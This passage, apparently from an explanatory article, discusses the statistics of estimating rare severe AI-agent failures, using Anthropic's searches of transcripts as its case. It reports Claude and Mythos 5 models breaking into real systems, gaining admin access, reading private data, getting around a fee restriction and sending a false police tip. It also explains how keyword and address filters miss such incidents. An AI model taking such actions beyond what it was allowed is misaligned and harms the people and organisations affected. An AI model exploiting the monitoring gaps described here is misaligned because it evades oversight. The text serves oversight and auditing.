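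At 20 failures per million, using the grader makes the estimate worse. In a random sample of 3,000 transcripts, the grader will flag about 30 by mistake, and the sample will probably contain no severe failures. The correction then subtracts 30 ÷ 3,000, or 1%, from the flag rate of 1.0019%, which gives about the right answer. But if the sample contains 25 false alarms, the estimate becomes about 1,690 failures per million, and if it contains 35, the estimate becomes about −1,650. The 95% interval extends about 3,600 per million on either side of the estimate. The rule of three, applied to the same 3,000 labels without the grader, gives a range of 0 to 1,000 per million.

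A later version of the method uses the data to decide how much weight to give the grader. If the sample contains no severe failures, it can't show any relationship between them and the grader's flags, so the weight falls to zero. The usual formula then gives zero for both the estimate and its margin of error. Anyone using this version for rare failures should replace that margin with an exact binomial limit, which the rule of three approximates when the sample contains no failures.

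Recent corrections for language-model judges often start from the Rogan–Gladen formula and widen the interval to account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. This is better than reporting the raw flag rate, and the developer in the example would at least see that the estimate is useless. The correction can't fix this, because with 10,000 labelled harmless transcripts the interval would still extend about 2,100 failures in each direction.

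A simpler reason these methods add little to a pipeline is that the grader gives the same verdict to every transcript it discards. If people read everything it flags, the remaining uncertainty is about those discards. The grader's scores do vary among them, and are best used to decide where to sample more heavily.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's searches for break-ins show how hard it is to interpret a search that finds nothing new. Anthropic began the first search, of 141,006 runs, on 23 July 2026 and had identified three incidents by the next day. It later explained that it had used an AI agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident.

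According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the fourth incident began when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. It then got into a real organisation's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. In its recorded reasoning, the model never described the environment as a simulation, whereas Mythos 5 did so constantly. A search for mentions of a simulation would therefore have missed this incident.

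The second search covered 481 million transcripts, including all those from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and others from training environments, subagents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, passing 9.2 million transcripts to Claude and discarding about 472 million. The only incidents the search found that were as severe as the break-ins were the four Anthropic already knew about.

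The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. If those four were a random sample of such incidents, we could be 95% confident that the search's sensitivity is at least 47%. The table shows how many further incidents the null result would rule out at different values of the true sensitivity.

| Sensitivity of the search | Further incidents ruled out with 95% confidence |
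|---|---|
| 90% | 2 or more |
| 47% | 5 or more |
| 20% | 14 or more |

The four weren't a random sample, though, since they all came from one partner's tests and Anthropic knew what to look for. The 47% is therefore too high to use as a general lower limit. Still, scanning for addresses reliably finds this kind of failure, and the Claude review evidently detected the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed. These transcripts seem unlikely to contain many more break-ins like the known ones.

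The result is much weaker evidence about other severe failures. If an agent destroyed data on an internal system and its transcript contained no web address or public IP address, the first scan would have dropped the transcript. A random sample of practical size couldn't rule out such failures. If people read 3,000 of the 472 million dropped transcripts and found nothing, the rule of three would still give a 95% upper bound of about 472,000 failures. To rule out even one failure with 95% confidence, they would have to read about 448 million transcripts. A second automated search for signs of destroyed data or sabotage would be a far better use of time.

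The null result also depends on Anthropic's threshold for severity. The unintended actions it reported a month later included exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. These don't contradict the earlier statement, because Anthropic ranks them well below the break-ins. But a developer using the running example's definition might count the server case as severe if the owner could plausibly have suffered a serious loss.

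Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was another of these unintended actions. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, almost three weeks after publishing the null result. If the July transcript was among the 481 million, either the search missed it or Anthropic judged it too minor to mention. If it wasn't, the search didn't cover every test in which a model could act on a real website.

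Other organisations' tests are a further gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and found the behaviour itself. Anthropic's account of its own search doesn't cover that incident. Nine in 43 is a far higher rate than seven in 481 million, even if the nine were less serious. A set of transcripts can have a tiny average failure rate while one small group within it has a very high one, so it matters whether a search includes every such group.

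Network records would be a useful check because they don't depend on how anyone collected or graded the transcripts. A developer could list every test machine that contacted an outside address and confirm that the search had included its transcript. Anthropic acknowledged in July that it and its partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. Comparing the logs with the transcripts searched would probably have revealed the missing set, if the logs were complete.

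METR is independently investigating the four incidents. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR gets wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, which METR and Anthropic can extend. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Its October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report was a separate, lighter piece of work. Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions.

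The investigation could provide the second list that capture-recapture needs. METR would have to choose its own transcripts, including some that Anthropic's scan dropped, and record its findings before comparing them with Anthropic's. If METR found six severe cases this way and Anthropic's search had found only three of them, the search's estimated sensitivity would be about 50%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 88%. If METR starts from the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged, it can test Claude's review of them but can't learn anything about the other 472 million.
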